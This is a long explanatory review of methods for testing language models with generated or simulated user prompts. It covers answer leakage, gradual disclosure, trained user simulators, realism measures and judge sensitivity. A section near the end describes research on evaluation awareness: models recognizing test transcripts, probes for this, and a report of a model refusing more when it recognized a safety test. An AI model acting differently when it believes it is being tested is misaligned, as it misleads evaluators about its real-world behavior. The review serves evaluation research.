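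Filtering also makes the comparison uneven. The pupil now appears only with intent C, so if C is the easiest intent, the tested model will seem to serve pupils best. A fair comparison of all four users would include only intent C in the polite and casual styles, which is 8 of the 27 cells. Leaving out the pupil allows a comparison of the other three users over 18 cells.

An average over the cells also doesn't estimate how often a model fails in real use, because the grid gives rare and common kinds of request the same weight. Husain and Shankar warn that testers can't use generated prompts to measure how common a failure is. DataMorgana lets testers adjust how often each kind of request appears, but this helps only if they already know what real users ask.

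### When a prompt gives away the answer

A specification may include facts that the tester needs to grade the tested model's response. Suppose one of these facts is that a user's laptop can't connect to Wi-Fi because its network driver is out of date. The user knows only that the connection fails, so a prompt that mentions the driver gives the tested model the diagnosis. The obvious precaution is to show the model that writes the prompt only what the user knows.

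That precaution isn't always enough, because the writing model may have learned the answer in training. In *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation*, Ma, Wanyan and colleagues (2026) had eight language models write 77,004 search queries from the UQV100 backstories. One backstory concerns a friend who is worried about their health after visiting Britain during the mad cow disease outbreak. Where a person might type "mad cow disease symptoms in humans", a model wrote "NHS guidance prion disease symptoms classic vs variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob", using medical terms that the friend would probably learn only from the search results.

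To find such cases, the team's software looked up where each concept in a query could have come from. It flagged a concept as coming from the answer side if all of these were true:

- The backstory didn't contain it.
- None of the UQV100 workers had used it for that backstory.
- It was prominent in documents that answer the query.
- It wasn't a generic term.

The software flagged 7.4% of the concepts, leaving out generic ones, and found at least one case in 97 of the 100 topics. But in two of the five versions of the instructions, the team showed the models material from the answer documents to see how much the rate would rise. In the three versions that gave only the backstory, the rate was between 5.6% and 6.8%.

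Three people reviewed 220 of the flagged concepts and judged that only 45.5% would require research. Another 45% were things a person could already know, and the rest came from the backstory after all. Ma and colleagues argue that the middle group is also a problem, since people wouldn't normally put those concepts in a first query. That is plausible, but it is a weaker kind of leakage. The definition of leakage also automatically gives human queries a rate of zero, so, as the team acknowledges, the study can't show that models leak more than people do.

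With a plain instruction, 33.5% of queries contained at least one flagged concept. Telling the models to avoid concepts that the backstory didn't support lowered this to 20.7%. Telling them to write as an expert raised it to 41.5%, which matters for any test that varies user expertise. Some of those cases are probably legitimate, because an expert would know the terms. A tester who wants expert users should write down what the expert knows.

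Filtering the finished queries worked better. When the team generated many candidates for each backstory and kept the one with the fewest flagged concepts, 99 of the 100 topics had a query with no flagged concepts. The same software chose the queries and judged the result, so the result doesn't measure leaks that the software can't detect. A language model isn't a good substitute for human reviewers, because the six that the team tried labeled as common knowledge 16% to 32% of the concepts that people thought required research.

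Leaked concepts can make a test easier. Deleting them from a query worsened the search results more than deleting the same number of other words. Across the whole collection, though, the rate of flagged concepts explained less than 2% of the variation in search performance. Leakage may therefore have little effect on an average score but still ruin particular items, such as the one about the Wi-Fi driver.

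### Revealing a request piece by piece

So far, each prompt has contained the whole intent. In a conversation, users often start with an incomplete request and add details later. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tests what happens when a model receives the same information gradually.

"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" splits 600 complete instructions into pieces called shards. One instruction is a math problem that asks how long Jay needs to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. The first shard is "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" Later shards give the number he makes per hour, the number he needs and how fast they melt.

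A user simulator is a language model that plays the user and has a goal the tested model can't see. Here the simulator was GPT-4o-mini, which revealed at most one shard per turn, choosing whichever fitted the conversation and rewording it to sound natural. A conversation ended when the tested model answered correctly or the simulator ran out of shards.

Splitting an instruction also changes its wording, so the team needed a way to separate the two effects. They tested each model in three conditions:

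- The original instruction in one prompt.
- All the shards in one prompt, as a bulleted list.
- The shards one at a time.

Across six kinds of task, 15 models scored on average 95.1% as high with the bulleted list as with the original, but only about 61% as high with the gradual version. Most of the loss therefore came from receiving the information gradually, though the simulator's rewording could have contributed a little, since the bulleted list didn't include it. Smaller models lost more from the bulleted list than larger ones, which suggests that they were more sensitive to wording.

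The tested models often answered too early, filled in missing details with assumptions, and then relied on their earlier attempts. In the snowball problem, a model given the rate and the target but not the melting can correctly calculate 3 hours. Once the melting is included, the answer becomes 5 hours, and the model has to abandon its earlier work.

A further test supports this explanation. On four of the tasks, the team added a final message that repeated every shard. GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1 to 76.6, but it had scored 90.9 with the bulleted list alone. The final message contained everything the model needed, so something about the earlier conversation was still lowering its score.

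Gradual disclosure also made results much less predictable. For a given instruction, a model's scores in its best and worst runs differed by about 50 points on average. With the temperature set to zero for both the simulator and GPT-4o, the gap was still about 30 points, but it nearly disappeared when GPT-4o received the original instruction in one prompt. A tester who uses conversations therefore needs many more runs to detect an effect of wording. All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the drop may be quite different for current models.

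### Training a model to play the user

Laban and colleagues used a model trained as an assistant to play the user. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flipping the Dialogue* that such models simulate users poorly because they are trained to write complete, well-organized text. Naous and colleagues trained a dedicated user simulator, UserLM, on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

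First, GPT-4o wrote an intent for each of the 384,336 conversations that remained after near-duplicates were removed, summarizing what the user wanted without the details. In one of the examples that guided GPT-4o, a user asks whether an allergy drug causes weight gain, then whether antihistamines do, and then how much weight they could lose by cutting out sugar. The intent for this example is that the user wants to learn about strategies for losing weight and the effect of certain drugs on weight.

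The level of detail was a compromise, because a tester couldn't direct the simulator to a particular task without an intent, but a simulator given every detail mostly repeated the specification. GPT-4o read the whole conversation before writing the summary, so an intent may include goals that the user developed only later. For example, the person asking about the allergy drug may not have been thinking about sugar at first.

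The team then trained UserLM to produce the user's messages from the intent and the conversation so far, whereas an assistant model learns to produce the assistant's replies. UserLM also learned to produce a marker when the user would end the conversation. The training set had about 344,000 conversations, which gave just over a million examples, and the larger version of UserLM has 8 billion parameters.

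UserLM's opening messages were about as varied as real users'. On a measure of how few words two messages share, UserLM scored 94.6%, real users 94.0% and GPT-4o 74.4%. But these messages came from different intents, so much of the variety could come from their topics. A later experiment is more relevant to testing wording because it generated ten conversations for each intent. On average, two UserLM conversations about the same intent differed in 71% of their combined vocabulary, compared with 40% for GPT-4o.

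UserLM also copied less from the statement of intent than GPT-4o did. Excluding common words like "the", 2.7% of the words in UserLM's messages also appeared in the statement, compared with 1.7% for real users and 7.7% for GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o had instructions to spread the information over several turns. UserLM's pace varied more too. For a typical task, its conversations ranged from about two turns to about seven, while GPT-4o's ranged from four to just over five.

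UserLM also kept to its original question more often than GPT-4o when an assistant failed to answer it and suggested a different topic (95% of the time versus 71%).

Naous and colleagues tested how the simulator affects an assistant's measured success, using 65 math and programming tasks from Laban and colleagues' collection. GPT-4o, the assistant throughout, solved 74.6% of the tasks when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM did. The team considers the lower figure a more realistic estimate.

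The drop doesn't measure the effect of wording, though, because the two simulators didn't convey the same intent. In 44% of conversations, UserLM added a demand that wasn't in the specification, such as avoiding Python's built-in min and max functions. GPT-4o did so in 1%. UserLM also left out information in the math problems, where every piece is necessary. No assistant could reliably solve the snowball problem, for example, without knowing how fast the snowballs melt. On average, UserLM revealed only 76.5% of the pieces in these problems, compared with 97.1% for GPT-4o.

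The results by task type fit this explanation. The assistant's success fell from 85% to 46% in math but only from 70% to 63% in programming. Together with the overall scores, these figures imply that math made up about a third of the tasks and accounted for nearly three-quarters of the overall drop.

Some of the gradual disclosure in this experiment came from the team's rules rather than from what UserLM had learned about users. The team rejected any UserLM message longer than 25 words, because longer ones tended to reveal the whole problem at once. It also prevented UserLM from starting a message with "I", "You" or "Here" and from ending a conversation.

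Real users forget details and add demands, so an assistant that copes with this is more useful. But to isolate the effect of wording, a tester should compare only conversations in which the simulator revealed every requirement and added none. Naous and colleagues had already used a language model to identify which pieces each message revealed, so filtering the conversations this way would have been a fairly small extra step.

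### Controlling what each turn does

*Intent Speaks Louder* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) addresses a different way to lose control of a simulator. Suppose an assistant suggests a hotel that exceeds the user's budget. The simulated user should object, but the simulator might write a natural-sounding message that accepts the suggestion. The conversation then no longer tests whether the assistant can correct its mistake.

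The UserIDA paper divides user messages into six actions: starting a task, changing it, supplying information, correcting the assistant, setting its role or tone, and accepting or continuing. It calls these actions intents, but an action is much narrower than everything a user wants from a response. UserIDA, the paper's user simulator, receives an action for each turn and generates the wording.

In one example, the assistant has just outlined a story about a teenager who causes an earthquake. UserIDA wrote "Write it again, but make sure there is no mention of earthquakes" when told to change the task, and "This does not really fit my description; please try again" when told to correct the assistant.

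The team trained UserIDA on about 445,000 real user messages labeled with their actions, then used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several messages and a scoring rule rewards the better ones. The rule always ranked a message that performed the wrong action below one that performed the right action, even if the wrong one was closer to the real user's message. When the team rewarded only quality, measured mainly by closeness in meaning to the real message, UserIDA's messages became more similar to real ones but performed the requested action slightly less often.

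On new conversations, UserIDA performed the requested action 86.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% for GPT-4o, 62.3% for an earlier simulator called USP and 44.9% for UserLM. UserLM's low score is consistent with its resistance to distraction because the tests measure different things. UserLM learned to pursue one general goal but wasn't trained to follow an instruction for each turn.

Different conversations call for different actions, so a simulator could score well partly by guessing what a user would do next. The team therefore selected conversations in which people thought any of the six actions could plausibly come next, and requested all six from the same point. UserIDA performed at least four of the six correctly in 91.7% of these conversations. The best outside model, an ordinary Llama model with examples in its prompt, did so in 22.9%, while UserLM and USP did so in about 2%. The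 reported results for this test don't include GPT-4o.

The comparison favors UserIDA because the same language model labeled its training data, determined which messages earned a reward and scored the final test. That model agreed with expert labels 87.9% of the time, so UserIDA may have learned some of that model's mistakes. UserIDA's advantage over the other dedicated simulators is probably too large for this bias to explain, but its lead over GPT-4o is less certain.

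Errors also accumulate over a conversation. UserIDA performed every requested action in only 58% of the multi-turn conversations tested, even though each turn started from the real conversation up to that point. A message can also perform the right action with the wrong content. For example, removing the earthquake and moving the story to Japan both change the task, but they result in different stories. To keep the whole intent fixed, a tester would have to specify each turn's requirement as well as its action.

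## Whether generated wording resembles what people write

Prompts with the same intent can be compared with each other, but a tester who wants to predict how a model will do in ordinary use also needs prompts that resemble what people write. Suppose a tester writes 50 prompts for the 100-word summary, all with the same intent. If all 50 are polite, complete sentences, a model could pass every time and still fail a user who types "colleague needs this, 100 words max".

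A perplexity check like AUGMENT's doesn't establish whether generated wording resembles what people write. It rejects sentences to which a language model assigns low probability, but polished, complete sentences usually have high probability. Several studies have therefore compared generated messages directly with messages that people wrote.

### People and simulators on the same tasks

τ-bench is a benchmark for customer-service agents, which are language models that can use software tools to look up and change records. Its tasks involve an airline or a shop. Each task has a database, company policies and an instruction describing what the customer wants, such as a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. Only the user simulator sees this instruction, so the agent has to learn the customer's goal from the conversation. At the end, a program compares the database with the expected result,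 and the agent passes or fails.

Because τ-bench states the goal separately from the conversation, a person can replace the simulator. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks, with three different people attempting each task. They then had 31 language models play the same customers. GPT-5.2 was the agent throughout.

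In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and ZIP code, the person playing the customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, in the same role, wrote "Sure! My name is Daiki Johnson and my ZIP code is 80273", then volunteered that it didn't remember the order number. The table shows how often such differences occurred across all tasks.

| Type of user message | People | GPT-4o |
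|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contains a polite expression, such as "please" | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expresses uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changes strategy or suggests an alternative | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Zhou and colleagues combined many such comparisons into an index from 0 to 100. Four of its six parts cover communication style, how the user reveals information, how they seek clarification and how they react to problems. Each feature scores 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H), where M is the simulator's rate for that feature and H is the human rate. GPT-4o's politeness, for example, scores 100 × 30.6 / 64.3, or about 48. The fifth part compares how often the agent succeeds with the simulator and with people on tasks of similar difficulty. The sixth compares the simulator's ratings of the agent with people's ratings.

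The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. The simulators did worst on communication style, where the highest score was 60.8, against 87.4 for people. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 overall, but the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. None of the 31 models is among the leading models of late 2026, but this pattern gives little reason to assume that newer models have closed the gap with people.

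The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Most of the general-purpose simulators gave it a higher score than people did. Zhou and colleagues argue that simulators create an "easy mode" by revealing information early and cooperating even when the agent makes mistakes.

That explanation is plausible, but the customers' wording may not account for the whole difference. A person might misread the instruction or forget a requirement, and the program would fail the agent for missing something nobody had requested. People judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the program marked as failures. Some of these people may have asked for something slightly different from the instruction, though others may have missed an error or accepted a reasonable alternative.

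A lower agent score doesn't prove that a simulator is realistic either. The agent scored below 63.6% with all four simulators trained specifically to imitate people, including UserLM. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' difficulty in following complicated instructions. The human reference is also imperfect, since paid volunteers playing a customer may be more patient than someone who has really lost a refund.

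### Making simulated users more realistic

Telling a simulator how people behave can make its messages more like theirs in some ways and less in others. Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human rate of 11%. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and the share with a long dash rose from 59% to 73%, compared with 1.7% for people. The overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

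Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, tried changing the simulator's activations instead. They first built an LLM judge that rates messages from 1 to 5 for brevity, informality and how little information they reveal at once. To check the judge, they hid the last user message in real chatbot conversations and had GPT-5 reconstruct it from the rest. Across 998 pairs, the real messages averaged 4.07 and the reconstructions 2.94. The real message scored higher in 63.2% of pairs and lower in 11.8%.

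The comparison shows a clear difference in style, but the scale measures resemblance to a typical user. A person who writes long, careful requests would score poorly on it. GPT-5 also had to guess what the user wanted next, so the two messages in a pair could differ in intent as well as wording.

The team had Qwen 3.5 9B reflect on 720 conversations, once as the user and once as the assistant, and averaged the difference between the two sets of activations to find a direction that represents the user's role. They then added this direction to the model's activations as it wrote, a technique called steering.

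For a request about assembling furniture, the unsteered model wrote a long sentence about reviewing the manual, organizing the parts and checking that everything was secure. The steered model wrote "Hi, I need help assembling a piece of flat-pack furniture", then asked for guidance. At the layer the team used for most tests, strong steering raised the average rating from 1.51 to 3.76. Thirty people rated a sample of 200 requests and also found the steered ones more like a user's, with averages of 2.23 before steering and 3.77 after.

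Steering also made the messages copy more from the goal statement. A measure of how much of a message repeats the goal's words in order rose from 0.30 with weak steering to 0.63 with strong steering. Shorter messages leave less room for other words, which may explain some of the increase, but the copying is still a problem for a tester who wants wording independent of the specification.

The steered model also exaggerated some behavior. When it played a student in a math-tutoring test, 24.7% of its messages contained a mistake, compared with 9.7% of real students' messages, and 57.2% expressed doubt, compared with 33.7%. When the team gave the simulator profiles of individual students, strong steering made their characteristics less distinct. That makes steering less useful for testing wording, which requires a range of users.

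*AutoSim* (Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer, 2026) compared changes to the prompt with changes to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It studied conversational search, in which a user looks for information over several messages. The default simulator averaged 37.5 words per message, while the human-written messages averaged 12.8.

They trained a classifier to tell simulated messages from human ones and measured its AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen simulated message as more likely to be simulated than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

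| Simulator | Classifier's AUC |
|---|---|
| Default prompt | 0.88 |
| Best result from editing the prompt | about 0.85 |
| Prompt with examples of human messages | 0.94 |
| Trained weights | 0.45 |

Length was the most visible difference, but not the only one. The simulator that received human examples wrote messages averaging 12.3 words, almost exactly the human length, and the classifier still identified them easily.

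For the trained version, Zerhoudi and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on human messages. They then repeatedly had it generate several candidates, kept those the classifier rated most human, and trained it on them. A second type of classifier did no better than chance at telling its messages from human ones, with an AUC of 0.51.

Three people also tried to identify the human user in pairs of dialogues. Each was right in at least 28 of 30 trials when the other user was the default simulator, but in only 4 to 11 when it was the trained one. The researchers conclude that people couldn't tell the trained simulator from a human. However, guessing should give about 15 correct answers, so someone who got only four right had probably noticed a difference and misinterpreted it.

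More realistic wording changed the estimate of how well a search engine works. The team ran a keyword search with each query and scored the results from 0 to 1, with higher scores when relevant passages appeared near the top. On 116 turns from a difficult collection, the human queries averaged 0.016. The default simulator's queries scored 0.136 higher than the human queries, and those from a prompt that asked for short messages scored 0.087 higher. The trained simulator's queries scored 0.014 higher, a difference that could be due to chance.

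People often leave out details that the conversation has already established, while the default simulator tends to repeat them, which gives a keyword search more to match. On turns where the human query found nothing relevant, the default simulator's query found something relevant 57% of the time, compared with 14% for the trained simulator's. A system that uses the whole conversation to interpret each message might show less bias. On an easier collection, none of the simulators had a clear effect. The human messages also came from the benchmark's organizers, not from people searching for their own purposes.

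Training on real conversations has a similar advantage. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) compared generated messages with WildChat users' messages on ten statistics of vocabulary, grammar and predictability. A perfect match scores 1. The largest Gemma 3 model scored 0.51 when prompted to imitate a user and 0.86 after training on WildChat. Even a trained model with 4 billion parameters scored 0.75, compared with 0.64 for a prompted Gemini 3.1 Pro.

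### Behavior that simulators miss

A simulator can match the average user and still fail to reproduce unusual ones. If half of users write 5 words and half write 45, a simulator that always writes 25 has the right average length but doesn't match any user.

In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) tested how well 24 user simulators cover the range of real behavior. They took 5,000 WildChat conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing, and gave each simulator a summary of each user's goal. A language model then described the user's behavior in every real and simulated conversation, including how they made requests, gave context and responded to the assistant. The team grouped similar descriptions into 500 clusters and compared how often real and simulated users fell into each.

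This comparison can separate two kinds of failure. A simulator has low recall if it rarely shows behavior that is common among real users, and low precision if it often shows behavior that is rare among them.

The team summarized the overall difference as a divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. Two matched sets of real users had a divergence of 0.028 on coding and 0.020 on writing. The best simulators were Gemini 3.1 Pro on coding, at 0.246, and UserLM on writing, at 0.411, though UserLM's training data overlapped with the test conversations.

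On coding tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro captured users who asked for alternatives or rejected a proposed solution. It missed many terse, businesslike users who gave direct orders, and it invented enthusiastic ones who exchanged greetings and thanked the assistant repeatedly. A test that relied on it would include too few prompts like "100 words max".

Part of the measured gap may come from the assistant, because the real users were talking to ChatGPT and the simulators to a newer Qwen model. Real users might also have complained less or thanked the assistant more if they had received Qwen's answers. The comparison between two sets of real users doesn't include this difference, because both sets came from WildChat.

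The results also depend on the task, so a tester can't assume that a simulator that resembles people in one setting will resemble them in another. The simulator HumanLM-opinion had a divergence of 0.247 on coding, almost the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the lowest index of all 31 simulators in Zhou and colleagues' customer-service test.

Using several simulators can help if they behave differently. Choosing at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each conversation reduced the divergence on coding to 0.226. But many simulators resemble each other more than they resemble people, and Mehri and colleagues found that combining two similar ones didn't help. A tester could also use real conversations to find behavior the simulators miss, then write prompts to cover it.

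### Valid questions can be too easy

Generated test material can follow every rule and still be easier than what people write. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo recreate parts of two reading tests. CondaQA tests whether a model understands negation, and DROP requires reasoning about quantities.

CondaQA groups a question with several versions of a passage. In one passage, a fire destroys nearly all of a man's possessions except a guitar and a car, and the question is whether he could use the guitar afterward. An edited version lists the guitar among the things destroyed, which reverses the answer. A model gets credit for the group only if it answers correctly for every version.

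Gill and colleagues refined their instructions over several rounds. One member of the team then judged that 72.8% of the generated CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the generated DROP questions were valid. Sixteen language researchers then compared generated and human-written material without knowing which was which. They often preferred the generated version, probably because it was simpler and followed the guidelines more closely.

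The researchers then tested five models using only generated questions that had passed their checks. All five did better on the generated DROP questions than on the original ones. GPT-4o, for example, scored 84.8 on the generated questions and 61.7 on the originals, measured by overlap with the correct answer. Most models also did better on the generated CondaQA questions, but Llama-3.3-70B went from answering 51.2% of groups fully correctly to 36.4%, which moved it from first place to last.

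Llama's fall may partly be chance, because the percentages imply only 43 or 44 groups in each version. Some of the difference on DROP also comes from its creators' requirement that an older model couldn't answer the original questions. Gill and colleagues didn't apply that filter to the generated questions.

The new questions had different content, so the study doesn't isolate wording. It still shows why checking the validity of generated prompts isn't enough. A tester should also compare scores on generated and human-written prompts for the same intents. If the generated versions are consistently easier, their average score will overestimate how well the model serves people.

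### Wording that reveals a test

Artificial wording can also suggest to a model that it is being tested. Test prompts often ask for visible reasoning and strict formatting, as *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) points out, while everyday requests usually don't. If a model is more careful when it recognizes a test, its score will overstate how well it performs in ordinary use.

Models can often tell test transcripts from real ones when asked. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked where each came from. The models' AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, and the newest model from each of the three major companies did better than its predecessors. Needham and colleagues (2025) used 1,000 transcripts and found that the highest AUC was 0.83 overall and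 0.95 for transcripts of models working as agents.

The user's wording is only one clue to whether a transcript comes from a test. Li and colleagues found that it also mattered which model wrote the assistant's replies. In one experiment, all the judges considered conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 the most like real use. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that asking about a finished transcript can't show whether a model recognized the test while it was answering.

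Researchers have used probes to look for signs in a model's activations that it recognizes a test. But a probe trained on exam questions and casual chats may learn to detect multiple-choice formatting instead. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) varied format and context separately. She had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite real users' questions as multiple-choice or structured word problems, and used the opening lines of a dialogue-comprehension test as casual test prompts. She then trained two probes on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, a standard probe using only exam questions and ordinary chats, and a paired probe using all four combinations of format and context.

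| Prompt | Standard probe: "test" | Paired probe: "test" |
|---|---|---|
| Exam question | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Casual line from a test | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Real user's question in exam format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe had learned to detect the rigid layout rather than formality. Rewriting users' questions in an academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect on it.

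It is less clear what the paired probe learned. Its training data included examples from all four sources, and an opening line from a dialogue test differs from a chatbot request in many ways, so the probe may have recognized each prompt's source rather than whether someone was testing the model. Devbunova acknowledges that some prompts are only stand-ins for the intended conditions. The experiment is strong evidence against the usual method, but it doesn't establish that this model recognizes tests.

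Reliance on format may be less of a problem in larger models. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) finds that as models grow, their recognition of tests depends less on format and more on context. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports mixed evidence on whether this recognition changes behavior, but describes one study in which it made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests in a safety test.

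How realistic a prompt looks affects how to interpret a difference in results between wordings. Suppose a model obeys a 100-word limit more often when the prompt has labeled lines than when it is casual. The labels may make the limit clearer, or they may make the request look like a test. A tester could have another model estimate how likely each prompt is to come from real use. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) applies this method to partial transcripts of conversations. The tester could then check whether the labels still help among prompts that look equally realistic.

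### Unnatural wording as a stress test

Some tests don't need realistic wording. If a prompt clearly asks for at most 100 words and the model writes 180, the model has failed, even if people are unlikely to phrase the request that way. One such failure refutes a claim that the model responds to the intent regardless of wording. Strange prompts can also reveal shortcuts that ordinary prompts don't, such as the reliance on sentence patterns that Shaib and colleagues found.

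Wording that seems unnatural for a person may be normal in some products. Li and colleagues dropped a question from an earlier study because the question assumed that real requests always come from people. A program that sorts email, for example, may send a model thousands of requests in one rigid format, so prompts with labeled lines are more realistic for that product than casual messages.

Unnatural wording isn't necessarily difficult for a system. AutoSim's default simulator wrote unusually long queries, which were easier for the search engine. A system could pass hundreds of prompts like these and still handle short, incomplete requests badly. A stress test needs wordings that are hard for the model but whose intent a person would still understand.

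A stress test, like a grid of generated prompts, can't measure how common a failure is in real use. It might still rank models correctly, but that needs checking. AutoSim ranked search systems much as official human assessments did, whichever simulator wrote the queries. But it based that ranking on the model's judgments of the passages the systems returned, so the result isn't evidence that artificial queries preserve a ranking.

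Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking and main conclusions hold. In the summary example, a tester could run every combination of intent, user and style with generated prompts, then ask people to write requests for a few of the same intents. If the model handles the generated prompts well but often misses the limit in the requests people wrote, the tester should add more prompts worded like those before reporting a score.

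## Scoring responses over many wordings

Once a tester has responses to several wordings, a person or a program has to mark each response, and the tester has to turn the marks into a score. Mistakes at either step can create an apparent effect of wording or hide a real one.

### Marking errors that look like effects of wording

Suppose a program marks a multiple-choice quiz by checking whether the response is a single letter. One version of the prompt ends with "Response:", and the model writes "B". Another asks for a full sentence, and the model writes "I have chosen option B". The program marks the second response wrong, so the model seems sensitive to wording even though it gave the same answer both times.

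*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) investigated how much reported sensitivity comes from errors like this. The study tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each and greedy decoding throughout. A template is the text around a question, so the questions stayed the same. The multiple-choice templates varied the instruction, the option labels and the requested answer format.

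The team scored the responses in two ways. The first used fixed rules like those in earlier studies. For multiple-choice questions, software took the option to which the model assigned the highest probability as the model's answer. If a model is about to write "I have chosen", those probabilities may reveal little about which option it would pick. For NarrativeQA, which asks about long stories, the software measured word overlap with the reference answer, so "Fifty years" got half credit when the reference was "50 years".

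The second method used Gemini 2.0 Flash as an LLM judge. It received the question, the correct answer and the response, and decided whether the response matched the correct answer.

The difference was largest for Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. Under the fixed rules, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. (The paper also gives a range of 0.17 with the judge, but 12 scores with that standard deviation can't differ by more than about 0.025.)

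Hua and colleagues also ranked the models under each template and measured agreement between the rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and -1 when one is the reverse of the other.

| Benchmark | Models ranked | Fixed rules | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 open | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 open | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 open | 0.15 | 0.50 |
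| NarrativeQA | 1 open, 3 commercial | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | All 7 | 0.959 | 0.965 |

On MATH, the rules did almost as well as the judge because they included software that recognizes equivalent mathematical expressions. The problem is therefore the rigidity of the rules rather than the use of a program to score responses. A word counter is less prone to this problem, but it can still be affected by wording. If a polite request leads a model to open with "Of course, here's your summary", a simple checker counts those words toward the limit.

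Newer training doesn't explain the stability either. Llama-2-7B, an older model, had a standard deviation of 0.14 under the fixed rules and 0.018 with the judge.

To check the judge, three students marked the responses to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates, for 10,800 marks in total. The researchers compared the students' majority decisions with the judge's using kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at the level expected by chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.92 overall, but only 0.67 on NarrativeQA.

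The students' marks also contain the best evidence against the paper's conclusion that prompt templates hardly matter. All 12 templates gave the same result on only 73% of the questions, ranging from 88% on SimpleQA to 52% on GPQA Diamond. On the other 27%, the model was right with some templates and wrong with others, even though greedy decoding removes most sampling noise. The average stays steady because gains on some questions cancel losses on others. That is reassuring for someone comparing average scores, but not for a user who needs one particular answer. (On MATH, the templates also came with different worked examples, so wording isn't responsible for all of the changes there.)

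The models were also small or are now old. The open ones have 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the commercial ones are GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. All six benchmarks use questions with known correct answers, which makes the judge's job fairly easy. The finding may not apply to instruction following, where a 180-word summary breaks a 100-word limit however flexible the judge is. It is still a good reason to read a sample of failures from the worst wording before reporting a wording gap.

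### Judges react to wording too

The wording of an LLM judge's own prompt can also affect its verdicts. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 judges on 880 human-labeled items, giving each judge every item with two versions of the instruction. For example, one version was "Is this statement factually correct?" and the other was "Is the following statement accurate?", both requiring a yes or no answer.

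The researchers also repeated identical instructions to measure how often a judge's verdict stayed the same. They subtracted this rate from the rate of agreement between the two versions, so a negative result means that rewording changed more verdicts than repetition did.

| Judge's task | Possible answers | Change in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the coherence of a summary | 1 to 5 | -18.1 points |
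| Decide whether a statement is factual | Yes or no | -5.7 points |
| Choose the better of two responses | A or B | -4.5 points |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | A or B | -3.4 points |

Bellibatlu and colleagues treated 2 points as the smallest drop that matters in practice, a threshold they chose after seeing the first judge's results. Only the drops in coherence and factuality clearly exceeded 2 points once they accounted for the similarity of judges from the same company.

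The five-point scale explains much of the drop for coherence. When the team merged the ratings into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the drop shrank from 18.1 points to 7.4. A tester will therefore probably get more consistent marks by asking a judge whether a summary suits the colleague than by asking for a rating from 1 to 5.

The judges included no OpenAI models, and nobody independently checked that the paired instructions ask for the same judgment. The team had withdrawn an earlier version of the benchmark, partly because it always listed the correct candidate first, so a judge that answered "A" every time would have appeared perfectly stable and accurate.

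*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* found a larger effect with five judge models and five wordings of each instruction. At a temperature near zero, repeated runs of an identical instruction agreed with a kappa of 0.89. Across wordings, the average kappa was 0.40 in the paper's table but 0.24 in its text.

Some of the drop may come from changes in meaning. One version asks whether a response is "understandable", and another asks whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend", which is a higher standard. But people who rated responses using the same sets of instructions agreed with a kappa of 0.80, so changes in meaning probably don't explain most of the drop.

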